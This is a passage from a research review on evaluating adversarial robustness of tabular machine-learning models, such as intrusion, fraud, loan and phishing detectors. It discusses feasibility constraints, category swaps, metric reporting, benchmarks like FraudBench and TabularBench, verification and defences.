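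Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, similarly separates the features an attacker can change from those it cannot, using a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. An attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. This makes 42 of the 82 features changeable. The protocol, the counts of TCP flags and all statistics about the server's replies stay fixed. The same reasoning applies to the flag field in NSL-KDD, where an attacker cannot simply select the value REJ because it means that the server refused the connection.

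elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, turn such judgements into a number between 0 and 1. The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. One component is zero for any field that identifies the protocol, an address, a port, the service or the connection state. Another grows with the number of possible values, from 0.5 for a binary field to 1 for a field with more than 255. NSL-KDD's service field, with 70 categories, would get about 0.63 on this component but still score zero overall. The score therefore records an expert's assumption that categories are out of reach, and cannot serve as evidence for it.

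That assumption is reasonable for many attacks but not for all. An exploit for a web server has to reach the web service, whereas a scan for open services contacts many of them by design. A rule for each type of attack would be more accurate than one rule for the whole dataset. It would also change how we interpret some earlier results, such as those of the adaptive JSMA, which often succeeded by switching the service to IRC. Those examples can satisfy every protocol rule, but an exploit for a web server would fail if the attacker sent it to a chat service.

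### Categories on an application form

In fraud and loan data, changing a category may only require choosing another option on a form. Kireev and colleagues argue that the attacker is then limited by the cost of the change, rather than by whether anyone would notice a switch from Android to iPhone.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* estimates what it costs a fraudster to change features in a dataset of fraudulent bank-account applications. Switching from a paid email address to a free one, or from a valid phone number to an invalid one, costs $0.10, and reversing either change costs $10. A false payslip to support a different income costs about $10. A fraudster can increase the recorded number of email addresses used on a device for $0.10 but can never reduce it.

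A category swap in these fields is usually realisable, so a model's response to swaps is a much better guide to practical risk here than it is for network protocols. The inverse feature-mapping problem remains for another field in the dataset, which counts the applicants who share a zip code. The paper estimates that a change of address costs about $1, but a fraudster who wants a particular count would need to know how many other people had applied from each area.

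The meaning of a swap also depends on whether the applicant's circumstances change or only the answer on the form does. An applicant who finds a job may become a better risk, so approving the loan can be correct. One who falsely claims to have a job is as creditworthy as before. Both cases produce the same vector, but only the second is clearly an adversarial example.

### Where the attacker's input enters

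Whether an invalid vector matters depends on where in the pipeline an attacker can supply data. Network traffic goes through feature extraction, encoding and scaling before it reaches the model. Answers on a form are already separate fields, so they may pass through only the encoder.

| The attacker supplies | Fractional block, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0) | Impossible pair, such as http over UDP in NSL-KDD |
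|---|---|---|
| An object, such as traffic | cannot reach the model | cannot reach the model |
| A raw record with named fields | cannot reach the model | reaches it unless a check rejects the pair |
| The vector itself | reaches it unless a check rejects the block | reaches it unless a check rejects the pair |

A one-hot encoder writes a 1 for the category it receives and cannot produce 0.9. An attacker who supplies traffic or raw records therefore cannot use a fractional example, however confidently the model misclassifies it. The encoder does not check relations between fields, so someone who can upload a file of connection records could include an impossible pair of values. Researchers should also test misspelt or unknown categories, since some encoders turn them into all-zero blocks.

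An attacker who can write to the vector has no such limits. Fractional blocks are then real inputs, and excluding them from an evaluation would understate the risk. An attacker could have this access if a customer's own software encodes the data and sends the result to a remote model. The natural defence is to run the structural checks on every incoming vector. These checks take very little computation and limit the attacker to structurally valid vectors, although those can still contain impossible pairs.

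An attacker is unlikely to have direct access to an intrusion detector's feature vector. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, conclude that the attacker would have to compromise the component that extracts the features. They place attacks that work only in feature space among the least realistic. An attacker with that much control could disable or bypass the detector, and would have little reason to compute perturbations.

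### Editing eleven phishing pages

The most direct test of realisability is to build an object with the features in the adversarial vector. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this with phishing pages, where a researcher can edit a page's address and HTML and extract its features again. They collected 11 recent phishing pages that their neural network had detected, used an attack to generate an adversarial vector for each, and recorded whether they could edit the page by hand to match it. They repeated this for several attacks and several versions of CaFA.

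In their best versions, 6 of the 11 pages (about 55%) evaded the detector. The pages that the researchers could edit looked the same afterwards. The experiment shows that realisable examples exist, but with so few pages it gives only a rough idea of how common they are (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%). The researchers also judged for themselves which vectors they could implement, and a more persistent attacker might have implemented others.

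Enforcing structural validity helped immediately, for instance by keeping the length of a web address a whole number. Changing fewer fields also helped, because for each additional field the researchers had to edit another part of the page without disturbing the rest. Limiting the size of changes kept edits to the address small, whereas a very different address might have required buying a new domain.

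The mined denial constraints did not improve on the version that only changed few fields. They captured coarse relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the percentages of different kinds of links. The paper's example is a vector in which all of a page's links are empty and 20% of them lead to other sites. A mined rule set can therefore score fairly well on soundness and completeness and still miss the relations that determine whether someone can build the page.

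### Checking flows for contradictions

Editing objects by hand is slow, so some researchers check whether the numbers in a perturbed record contradict each other. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin and colleagues tested a neural network on 4,937 denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15. The network had 49 inputs, 24 about timing and 25 about volume, and no categorical fields. They perturbed the inputs with FGSM and PGD, then ran eight checks based on how the software computes the features. For example, two fields that store the same byte total must agree, the variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation, and a mean must lie between the minimum and the maximum.

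All the clean records passed the checks. The table gives results at the largest budget, an L∞ limit of 0.1, as shares of the 4,788 records that the network originally detected. The last column subtracts the evading records that failed a check.

| Features perturbed | Attack | Evaded the network | Evaded and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
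| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.4% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.9% | 0.1% |

PGD on the volume features had the highest success rate, but only one of its 3,895 evading records passed every check. Comparing whole datasets would not have revealed this, because the attack changed the correlations between features less than any other in the table, by an average of 0.063.

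The good result for timing features offers only limited reassurance, because seven of the eight checks concern only volume. The remaining one requires backward features to be zero when the server sent nothing, and it accounts for every timing violation that Espindola and colleagues found. The checks don't test, for instance, whether the mean gap between packets lies between the smallest and largest gaps, so many of the 60.2% could contain undetected contradictions.

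The near-total failure on volume features needs equally careful interpretation, because an attack that changes columns independently will almost always break an exact equation between them. Suppose the packet lengths in a flow have a standard deviation of 100 bytes and a variance of 10,000, and the largest values of these features in the training data are 500 and 250,000. A step of 0.1 of each maximum raises the standard deviation to 150 and the variance to 35,000, but the variance should be 150², or 22,500. Recalculating the variance from the standard deviation would fix this, and the model might still misclassify the record.

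Zaro tested whether this kind of repair weakens an attack, using eight identities among the features of CIC-IDS2017, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Averaged over the identities that involved a changed feature, between 74% and 93% of the perturbed flows broke the identity. Zaro then repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The table compares the detection rates without and with this repair. SimBA, the attack in the last column, changes one feature at a time and keeps the change if the model's score falls.

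| Model | Strongest attack tested, ε up to 0.2 | SimBA, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% → 99.8% | 99.8% → 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% → 99.8% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% → 94.3% | 18.7% → 20.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% → 93.2% | 66.7% → 65.6% |

The two tree models hardly ever failed with or without repair, so its effect is easier to judge on the two neural networks. SimBA at the larger budget evaded those networks about as often after repair as before. A high violation rate therefore shows that an attack ignored the rules, but not that enforcing them would have stopped it. Zaro acknowledges that a flow can satisfy the identities even if no sequence of packets would produce it.

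Espindola and colleagues also examined datasets in which someone had altered the packets before feature extraction. Every record passed the checks, as expected when software computes all the features from the same packets, so the result mainly confirms that the checks are sound. They do not report how many of these records evaded the network or whether the attacks still worked. They also could not match the altered records to the originals, partly because changing packet times can alter how the software groups packets into flows, so one connection may no longer correspond to one record.

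### How much feature-space results say about risk

Sceptics consider most research on evading intrusion detectors impractical. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) examine what an attack requires and find that feature-space attacks fail because the attacker lacks access to the feature vector. Attacks on real traffic don't need that access, but they must still satisfy all the constraints between features and keep the traffic working and harmful. According to the paper, published attacks of this kind have not properly tested whether the altered traffic still does harm. Its experiments also suggest that regular retraining makes gradient attacks less effective, because the gradients keep changing.

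Many attacks also need the model's output for thousands of inputs, but a detector sends its alerts to the defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues describe some exceptions, such as a system that automatically blocks what it detects, or a commercial product that the attacker can also buy. They consider the most realistic attacker to be one who alters traffic, can guess some of the features, and gets no feedback from the detector. They also warn that unrealistic studies can lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems.

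The weakest of the sceptical arguments comes from elShehaby and Matrawy, who count flags and protocol fields as an obstacle because an attacker cannot add an arbitrary amount to them. This limits gradient methods, but direct search methods avoid the problem by moving between valid categories. The more serious obstacle is that changing the protocol or service usually defeats the attack's purpose.

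The case for feature-space tests rests partly on the first result of Pierazzi and colleagues. If no permitted vector evades a model, no real object can either, provided the rules accept everything the attacker could produce. A thorough search that finds no evading vector is therefore more informative about real attacks than a search that finds one. Zaro ran an exact search on the two tree models and proved that, at a budget of 0.2, at least 99.8% of the tested flows had no evading vector within the permitted changes.

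That proof covers real traffic only if the 40 frozen features don't change. When an attacker sends more packets, the server's replies normally change too, which could move the flow outside the region that Zaro searched. Freezing features correctly limits the search to what the attacker can choose, but it also excludes the side effects of those choices.

Zaro would keep reporting robustness to perturbations as a measure of how stable a model's decisions are around attacks it already knows. Robustness is a poor guide to how well the model detects unfamiliar attacks. The FT-Transformer still detected 94.6% of known attacks under the strongest perturbation with a budget of up to 0.2, but it detected an average of only 22.8% of the flows from an attack family when Zaro left that family out of the training data.

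Feature-space examples could also be useful for training, even if no attacker could send them. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models on unrealistic examples and then attacked them with realistic ones. The training protected botnet detectors effectively, gave text classifiers limited protection, and did little or nothing for malware detectors. Using unrealistic examples could save a lot of time, because the realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example.

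Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the unrealistic examples with the realistic ones. Unrealistic examples helped when they moved records in similar directions to the realistic ones and about as far relative to the decision boundary. In the malware data, they moved records in other directions and not nearly as far. The botnet result, where unrealistic examples gave the best protection, is weaker evidence about real attacks because the "realistic" attack, FENCE, altered feature vectors under a set of constraints and did not produce actual traffic. The realistic attacks on text and malware altered actual sentences and program files.

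## Measuring and improving robustness with valid examples

Studies usually report an attack's strength as a single percentage, but they divide by different totals. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious connections and a detector catches 900 of them. A researcher runs two attacks on those 900. The first is a gradient attack that ignores validity. It produces 600 examples that evade the detector and 300 that are feasible, with 150 in both groups. The second searches only feasible records, so all 900 results are feasible, and 300 of them evade the detector.

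| Calculation | Gradient attack | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Evading ÷ attacked | 600/900 = 66.7% | 300/900 = 33.3% |
| Evading and feasible ÷ all records | 150/1,000 = 15% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Evading and feasible ÷ evading | 150/600 = 25% | 300/300 = 100% |
| Evading and feasible ÷ feasible | 150/300 = 50% | 300/900 = 33.3% |
| Evading and feasible ÷ attacked (feasible success rate) | 150/900 = 16.7% | 300/900 = 33.3% |

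The direct search produces twice as many usable evasions, yet it looks weaker in the first and fourth rows. The third row has a different flaw, because an attack that found only one evasion would score 100% if that evasion were feasible.

Dyrmishi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of generated adversarial examples that are misclassified. If the software returns a vector only when the attack succeeds, that rate is always 100%. They also note that robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only if the attack starts from correctly classified records. In the example, robust accuracy under the direct search is 60% over all 1,000 connections, not 70%, because the detector had already missed 100 of them before the attack.

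### What a robustness report should state

The feasible success rate still depends on what the researcher allowed the attack to do. The table shows one way to report the results of the direct search.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Encoding and scaling | full one-hot blocks of plain zeros and ones; numerical fields min-max scaled on the training data |
| Budget for each type of field | numerical fields move by at most 0.1 after scaling; at most two category swaps |
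| Validity test | structural checks plus protocol rules; every clean test record passes |
| Changeable fields | duration and bytes sent can only increase; service can change for scans but not for exploits |
| When the constraints applied | throughout the search, with a final check on the re-encoded record |
| Records attacked | the 900 malicious connections that the model detected |
| Search effort | 10,000 model evaluations per record; doubling this added 4 successes |
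| Control | random feasible changes within the same budget evaded on 40 records |
| Feasible success rate | 300 of 900 (33.3%) |

Giving the counts as well as the percentage lets readers calculate any of the other rates.

Few studies cover all the constraints. Of the 53 that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with feasibility in some way. Structural constraints appear in 38 studies, limits on changeable fields in 33 and relations between fields in 28, but all three appear in only 13. These figures include studies that considered a constraint without guaranteeing that their final examples satisfied it. 13 studies enforced relations implicitly, mostly by using a generative model to imitate the data, and the review cites evidence that up to 99% of the samples from such models can violate the constraints. Public code exists for only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review, so checking the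 rest would require reimplementing them.

### FraudBench

The stage at which a researcher applies the constraints can change a result by orders of magnitude. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compared four procedures on the same neural network, data and budget:

- no constraints
- filtering, which runs the unconstrained attack and then discards infeasible examples
- projection, which corrects selected fields after every attack step
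- projection with a mask that also freezes the fields an attacker cannot change.

The attack was CAPGD with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and ten steps. The four datasets were Lending Club loans, IEEE-CIS online payments, simulated card payments from the Sparkov generator, and real card payments with anonymised fields. The first number in each cell of the table is the number of feasible examples that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs. The second is the PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks fraud or default above legitimate records.

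| Data (PR-AUC without attack) | No constraints | Filtering | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (0.308) | 3.7 / 0.105 | 3.7 / 0.306 | 2,071.0 / 0.105 | 2,832.3 / 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | 0 / 0.075 | 0 / 0.433 | 93.7 / 0.079 | 4.3 / 0.412 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | 0 / 0.005 | 0 / 0.626 | 17.0 / 0.440 | 13.0 / 0.501 |

On the anonymised card data, Zeng and colleagues had no rules to apply, so filtering made no difference. The attack changed no predictions, but PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598, so a fall in PR-AUC doesn't necessarily mean that any fraud went undetected.

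The contrast on the Lending Club data is dramatic, but it comes from a loan formula and not from one-hot encoding. The monthly instalment must equal

amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,900 and leaves the instalment alone, the record is infeasible. The projection recalculates the instalment as $328.82. The unconstrained attack ignores this equation, which explains why so few of its examples survived the filter.

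The attack produced more feasible changed predictions here when fields were frozen, probably because the mask stopped it from breaking other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. Under projection alone, 2,071 changed predictions were feasible, or 73.2% of the total, so there must have been about 2,071/0.732 ≈ 2,829 in all, almost exactly the number with the mask. On IEEE-CIS, the mask made the attack much less effective, presumably because the model relies on fields that a fraudster cannot change.

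These counts should also be compared with the size of the test set. Based on the sampling procedure, the Lending Club test set should have about 26,800 loans, of which about 5,400 ended in default. The 2,832.3 successes are equivalent to 11% of the loans, or 53% of the defaults. Any changed prediction counts as a success, so some successes may be good loans that the model newly classified as defaults.

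PR-AUC cannot separate the procedures on this dataset because it had already fallen about as low as it can. With a default rate of 20%, ranking every default below every repaid loan gives a PR-AUC of about 0.107, so 0.105 is effectively the minimum (the exact value depends on how the software interpolates the curve).

### Whether any category changed

FraudBench's evidence on one-hot features comes from the IEEE-CIS and Sparkov datasets, where the projection sets the largest column of each block to 1 and the rest to 0. The preprocessing standardises only the numerical fields, so the one-hot columns hold zeros and ones. The attack clips each record to within 0.1 of the original before every projection. Changing a category requires a shift of 0.5, so the projection always restores the original category.

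If the code follows the published algorithm, all the feasible successes on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov came from changes to numerical fields. The experiment shows how well an attack works without fractional categories, but not how the models respond to a different card type or merchant category.

Comparing PR-AUC with and without projection suggests how much the fractional values mattered. On IEEE-CIS, projection raised PR-AUC only from 0.075 to 0.079, so the numerical fields were enough for the attack. On Sparkov, it raised PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, so much of the damage apparently depended on impossible mixtures of categories. This is consistent with Sparkov's encoding, which turns 11 fields into 75 columns, most of which must belong to one-hot blocks.

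The Lending Club examples may not all be structurally valid. For this dataset, Zeng and colleagues list a one-hot rule for the loan term but not for the loan's purpose, a categorical field that they say a borrower can influence. If the mask let the attack change the purpose, an example with fractional values in that block could count as feasible. The test for the loan term may also be lenient. The projection on this dataset doesn't repair one-hot blocks, yet 77.6% of its examples passed, so either the test tolerates small deviations or the attack didn't change the term.

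### Why filtering cannot show that a model is robust

Filtering measures how often an attack happens to produce feasible examples. Against the linear detector used earlier, an FGSM step of 0.1 always leaves the protocol block fractional, so a filter would discard every example and the measured success rate would be zero, even though changing tcp to udp evades the detector.

Filtered scores can also mislead someone choosing a model. Zeng and colleagues compared model families with Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search. On IEEE-CIS without constraints, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, had the lowest (0.037). After filtering, the order reversed, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the network at 0.432.

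But the network's filtered score is almost the same as its score without an attack, 0.433, and the same is true on the Lending Club and Sparkov data. With CAPGD, the filtered score on IEEE-CIS is exactly 0.433 even though no example passed the filter, and PR-AUC is undefined for an empty set. The software probably replaced each rejected example with the original record. If so, the filtered ranking mostly shows which model performs best without an attack.

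In *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 tabular models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) similarly found that, among models with standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks had no relation to robustness to attacks that respect the constraints. A linear relation appeared only for three of the five architectures, after adversarial training with synthetic data.

### When a constrained attack fails

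Building the constraints into an attack avoids the problem with filtering, but the attack may still be weak. CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, also supports relations between fields. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CPGD reduced a phishing model's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD reduced it to 10.9%. Across 20 combinations of dataset and model, CAPGD succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD did, and on 6,597 more. A researcher who had only CPGD could easily have concluded that the models were robust.

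The malware results in TabularBench deserve the same caution. All five architectures kept at least 93% accuracy under attack without special training, and Simonetto and colleagues describe the malware models as completely robust. But the dataset has 24,222 features, far more than the other datasets, so the attack's search may have covered too little of the space. Every published accuracy for it is a whole-number percentage, which suggests that the test used only about 100 records.

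A few checks that take little compute can expose a weak attack. Running the attack for longer should not produce many new successes, and a different type of attack should not do much better. The original attack should also beat random changes of the same size.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. They trained a neural network to imitate each target model, attacked the imitation with a form of PGD, and tested the resulting examples on the target. The control added random noise within the same L∞ budget. On CIC-IDS2017, with a budget of 0.05, the attack evaded the model TabICL 35.1 percentage points more often than noise did. With a budget of 0.5, the difference was only 0.6 points, because the model was sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

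The noise control is somewhat too easy to beat. PGD tends to move many fields by the full budget, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each field by half the budget on average. Moving every field by ε in a random direction would be a fairer comparison. For categorical fields, the equivalent control is to make as many random swaps as the attack does.

### Where exact methods can settle the question

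Only an exhaustive search or a proof can establish that no feasible adversarial example exists within a budget. One-hot blocks simplify this because a researcher can fix each combination of categories in turn and treat the model as a function of the numerical fields alone.

Suppose the linear detector gives the running record a score of 1.1, with a weight of −1 on the scaled byte count and 2 on the scaled duration. If each feature can move by 0.1 in either direction, these changes can lower the score by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The results below leave out the rules between protocol and service.

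| Protocol | Score with original numbers | Lowest score within the budget | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcp | 1.1 | 0.8 | always detected |
| udp | −0.5 | −0.8 | evades through the swap alone |
| icmp | 0.2 | −0.1 | evades only if the numbers change too |

Testing swaps and numerical changes separately would miss the evasion through icmp.

For a neural network, finding the exact minimum is harder, but a verifier can calculate a lower bound on it. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. For example, if the input to a hidden unit lies between −0.2 and 0.5, the output of max(0, z) lies between 0 and 0.5. If the final bound on the maliciousness score is above zero, no change within the budget can evade the model. A bound below zero is inconclusive, because the ranges may include combinations of values that cannot occur. The verifier can then split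 the ranges into smaller pieces and try again.

The protocol rules for NSL-KDD allow 682 combinations of protocol, service and flag, so verifying a record takes at most 682 such calculations. Verifying the whole test set could take over 15 million calculations, but a sample of 100 records would take at most 68,200. Running an attack first saves time, since a record with a known feasible evasion does not need to be verified.

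To handle wider data, the verifier can let a block be any point on its simplex, which covers all the categories at once. A proof for the whole simplex also holds for its corners, which are the only valid vectors. If the proof fails, the cause may be a fractional mixture, so the verifier can split the categories into groups and test each group separately. Limiting the number of swaps also reduces the work, as it does for enumeration.

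For tree ensembles, the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues can determine whether a valid adversarial example exists. Zaro's proof for two tree models kept the protocol fixed, so it does not cover category swaps. A search that stops early, like the BF* runs by Simonetto and colleagues, cannot prove that none exists. Even a complete proof covers only the stated constraints and budget.

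### Training on valid and invalid examples

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains the model to classify them correctly. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)],

where J is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. A researcher can restrict Δ to feasible examples or allow invalid ones as well. If the larger set contains every feasible example, a model that resists all of it also resists the feasible ones, though learning to do so may be harder and cost accuracy. But a larger number of invalid perturbations doesn't guarantee this. An L∞ budget of 0.3 includes countless fractional blocks and not a single category swap, so training with it gives no direct protection against swaps.

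Simonetto and colleagues trained models on PGD examples, which ignore relations between fields, and attacked them with CAA, which accounts for them. TabularBench reports the same results for models trained without synthetic data. The table shows accuracy before and under attack for seven of the 25 combinations in the benchmark.

| Data and architecture | Standard training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
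|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 / 8.9 | 93.9 / 56.7 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 / 58.0 | 94.3 / 90.0 |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 / 7.9 | 73.9 / 70.3 |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 / 53.6 | 15.6 / 12.1 |
| Credit, TabNet | 67.4 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 / 40.8 | 95.1 / 94.0 |
| Hospital, TabNet | 79.8 / 5.3 | 98.4 / 58.4 |

Training on constraint-blind examples can therefore protect a model against feasible attacks, but it can also ruin the model. These accuracies cover only the class under attack, such as phishing pages, so a model that labeled every page as phishing would score 100% in both columns. The rise in TabNet's clean accuracy on the hospital data, from 79.8% to 98.4%, could partly reflect a shift toward predicting the attacked class, so a report should also give the false-alarm rate.

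Other results also suggest that invalid examples can be useful. Zeng and colleagues trained their network on CAPGD examples, apparently without the projections, and tested it with projection and the mask. PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on the Lending Club data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. These gains agree with the 2022 botnet experiment by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, although unrealistic examples did little or nothing for their malware detectors. None of these experiments clearly tested protection against category swaps.

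Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records to the training data. On the phishing data, models given standard training with synthetic records were sometimes more robust than models given adversarial training without them. No generator was consistently best. Cutmix, the simplest, came first in 7 of 20 comparisons. It combines half the features of one record with half the features of another in the same class. If the software copies each categorical field as a unit, Cutmix always produces valid one-hot blocks, but it can still pair a service with the wrong protocol.

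### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models learn from large collections of synthetic tables. They then classify new records using a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAPGD and CAA on phishing, credit and hospital data.

Both foundation models were about as vulnerable as conventional ones. On the credit data, CAA reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy on the attacked class from 59.7% to 9.0%, TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%, and XGBoost's from 67.9% to 10.3%. Even without access to the foundation models, an attacker could use examples made against a VIME network to reduce TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%.

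The paper also proposes a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and replaces context records with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. The table gives TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing pages.

| Context | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| With CAPGD examples | 95.6% | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| With CAA examples | 96.2% | 96.1% | 69.4% |

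Using CAPGD for the defence raised accuracy under CAPGD attack from 47.6% to 94.7%, but gave almost no protection against CAA, which adds a genetic search. Testing with CAPGD alone would therefore overstate the model's robustness. Using CAA examples in the context did help, but some conventional models did better after adversarial training, such as STG, which kept 89.8% accuracy on the same data.

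The attacks in this study had a distance budget of 0.5. If that is an L2 distance, as in the original CAA experiments, the results probably don't test category swaps either.

Nassiri and colleagues tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on two intrusion datasets. All three models were vulnerable. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the attack's largest advantage over noise was between 51 and 54 percentage points for each model. The researchers kept only numerical inputs and enforced no feasibility rules, so the results are not evidence about categorical features and are only weak evidence about real traffic.

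### Rejecting malformed inputs

A system can also check each input before passing it to the model and quarantine any record that breaks a feasibility rule. In the example of 1,000 connections, a filter with the full set of rules would cut the gradient attack's evasions from 600 to 150 but would stop none of the direct search's 300.

Rejecting a malformed block is safer than silently repairing it. A repair turns (0.4, 0.6, 0) into a valid UDP record and passes it to the model, so the attacker can still change the category and the defender gets no warning. Since a correct encoder never produces a fractional block, rejecting one shouldn't cause false alarms, as long as the check allows for rounding errors and how the encoder handles unknown categories.

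Checks on numerical fields are less dependable. Zeng and colleagues tested a defence that clipped any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Under projection with the mask, PR-AUC stayed at 0.105 on the Lending Club data and fell from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. An attack that moves standardised values by only 0.1 will rarely push them past three standard deviations, so clipping could do little to stop it. Clipping may also have removed useful information from genuine records.

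Foundation models need the same checks on their context. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of 2,000 context records from CIC-IDS2017 by setting selected features to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelling the records benign. When they altered the features of malicious test records in the same way, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as benign. A range check on the context might have caught such extreme values, but it would miss alterations within the normal range.

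Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a defence designed for tables, called constraint augmentation. It adds binary columns computed from existing fields using exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Genuine records satisfy the resulting rules automatically, while an attacker who edits the vector without knowing the rules will probably break some. The protection depends on where the attacker's data enters the system. If the attacker submits a raw record and the defender's software computes the extra columns, those columns will always be consistent, and checking them will reject nothing.
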